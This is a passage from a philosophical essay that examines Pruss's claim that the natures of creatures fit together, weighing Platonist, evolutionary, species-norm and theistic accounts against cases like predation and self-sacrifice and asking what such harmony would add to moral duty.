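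A Platonist can explain Worth about as well as a theist can, but has no explanation for Harmony. A Form of the Good might exclude natures that aim at something bad, because nothing bad could share in it. But lakes and farms could both share in the Good, just as they could both imitate God, so participation alone doesn't keep the Dammers and Drainers apart. Keeping them apart requires someone to decide which creatures to put on the same planet, which God could do but a Form couldn't.

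### Evolution and the fit between species

Perhaps natures can fit together without anyone deciding that they should, because species that live together also evolve together. Squirrels that killed every tree they fed on would soon run out of food. If the Dammers and Drainers had shared a planet for a million years, one species would probably have died out, or both would have changed. Boyd (2004), in *Was Thomas Aquinas a Sociobiologist?*, quotes the biologist Ernst Mayr, who answered "an emphatic 'No'" when asked whether any process in evolution has to be explained by purposes. Boyd also describes E. O. Wilson's account of morality, in which early human beings had to cooperate to survive, so natural selection favoured people who were disposed to cooperate and who felt sympathy, guilt and shame. On this account, people later made rules that rewarded cooperation and punished those who broke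 them.

Pruss concedes that evolution might explain the ecological fit between species, provided we can also explain why creatures' behavior mostly matches what their natures aim at. Natural selection can explain why salmon swim upstream, but not why they *ought* to.

Some philosophers try to meet this condition by basing functions on evolutionary history. On their view, the function of a wing is roughly whatever wings did that enabled a bird's ancestors to survive and reproduce. There is then no coincidence to explain, because doing topology never helped a salmon's ancestors survive and reproduce. In October 2021 Pruss objected by imagining a planet whose history exactly matches ours, but where a powerful alien is ready to make events follow a script. If a bird there had failed to fly away from a predator, the alien would have moved it to safety, and it would have reproduced anyway. Every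 bird flies away as scripted, so the alien never intervenes. It therefore isn't true on that planet that the birds would have failed to reproduce without using their wings, yet their wings surely still have their function.

This refutes a theory that defines functions by what would have happened without them. It seems less effective against one that defines them only by what actually happened, because the wings did save the birds. Pruss made a better objection in 2015, at least for ethics. He finds it hard to believe that events thousands or millions of years ago could be part of what makes an act right today. If we learned that mercy had spread among our ancestors by a fluke, we wouldn't conclude that the traveller may leave the medicine on the bench.

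Foot's species norms avoid this problem because they don't depend on how a species came about. They also make the salmon seem much less puzzling. If we learn what salmon ought to do by studying how they live, they can't have a secret purpose that all of them have always failed to achieve.

Evolution seems to explain some Harmony, but mostly among creatures that have had to live together. Boyd also complains that Larry Arnhart, who uses Wilson's biology to support Aquinas, leaves out goods that only reason can discover, such as truth and virtue. Those goods may fit together without much help from evolution or God. The stranger can learn some topology without leaving any less for the traveller, whereas the Dammers' good causes trouble because it takes up space.

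### Wolves, deer and drought

Many goods do require space, food, or another animal's body. A wolf flourishes by eating deer. Wolves may keep a herd healthy and stop it from stripping the forest, but that doesn't help the deer they eat. In a drought, two healthy deer may need the same last pool of water. These ordinary cases seem to count against Harmony about as strongly as the circle of life counts for it.

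Pruss can fairly reply that he claimed only a significant degree of fit, and that he had in mind the good of the ecology at large. But this reply weakens the comparison with ethics. If Harmony is compatible with one creature's flourishing by eating another, it is also compatible with my flourishing at your expense, as long as the whole goes well. The traveller needs to know whether her good fits the stranger's, and she can't learn that from the fact that her good fits the ecology's.

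A theist might say that the conflicts also belong to a good plan. Pruss (2004), in *The Cosmos as a Work of Art*, discusses evils that seem pointless, unlike dangers, which make courage possible. He argues that if the universe is like a work of art, we can't easily tell that any evil in it really is pointless, just as someone who has heard only a few bars of a symphony shouldn't complain about a discord. He adds that we can still learn something about God's goodness from the good things in the universe.

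If this works, it stops the deer from being evidence against God, but it doesn't restore Harmony. A composer may write a dreadful part for the second violin because the symphony needs it. If the universe is like that, the good of the whole may be why some creature's good doesn't fit with other creatures' good.

Koons isn't sure that the universe as a whole has an end of its own. All created things share an end in God's glory, but in *Divine Providence and Human Freedom* Koons denies that this gives them a single end as a group. He considers three candidates for a good of the whole: justice in the distribution of benefits, the variety of ways in which things participate in God, and the beauty of the universe. He doubts that it makes sense to ask whether God has been fair between us and rational animals in the Andromeda galaxy, since justice seems to require that we already form some sort of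 system with them. Variety and beauty don't guarantee Harmony either. A universe with both Dammers and Drainers would be more varied than one with only Dammers, and the war between them might add to its beauty.

So the evidence from other species supports at most a limited fit. The best evidence for Harmony among human beings is that people usually do better with friends, honest neighbours and fellow students than without them. We can know this without settling why.

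### What would harmony add to a duty?

If God did make human natures to fit together, this might help us work out the *content* of our duties. A man might say that he was born to dominate, and that driving a family off their land develops his gifts. If we believe in Harmony, we have a reason to think he has misread his nature, because what really perfects him is unlikely to ruin his neighbours. But we can draw this conclusion only if we already know that losing their land is bad for them, and most of us would think that harm is reason enough for him to stop, without a theory of his nature.

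Harmony is also too general to settle the details. Knowing that people's perfections broadly fit together wouldn't tell us how far the traveller must walk with the medicine. In December 2022 Pruss wrote that it isn't necessarily wrong for a government to take a fifth of your lifetime income in tax, but it would be wrong for it to take one of your kidneys, even though you might reasonably prefer to lose the kidney. He doubts that we could derive this difference from facts about value and a few abstract principles. In an earlier post he pointed out that the United States rule book for fencing is over two hundred pages long, and that human life is more complicated than fencing.

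Leibniz wanted a guarantee that our duties to others will never really conflict with our own good. Harmony doesn't provide one if it means only a broad fit between natures. Human beings generally flourish by helping one another, but Kolbe died in another prisoner's place. To guarantee that he lost nothing, God would have to provide for him individually, probably after death. That requires more than the design of human nature, and none of Pruss's arguments supports the claim that God does it.

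In February 2024 Pruss observed that natural law has an advantage in explaining the force of a duty over theories that place the source of our obligations outside us. If my obligations come from my own nature, I can't sensibly ask why I should follow it, as I might ask about a stranger's orders. He thinks this remains true even if my nature comes from God, at least on the orthodox Aristotelian view, because there was never a "me" without that nature on whom God could impose it. So a believer can trace her duties to God, as Murphy's concurrentism also does, without regarding them as commands imposed from outside.

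It is still hard to see how Harmony could make a duty more binding. Suppose the traveller became convinced that human natures fit together by luck, and that on another planet the Dammers are flooding somebody's farm. The stranger would need his medicine as much as before, even though she might feel less at home in the universe and might lose one reason to expect that kindness will do her good.
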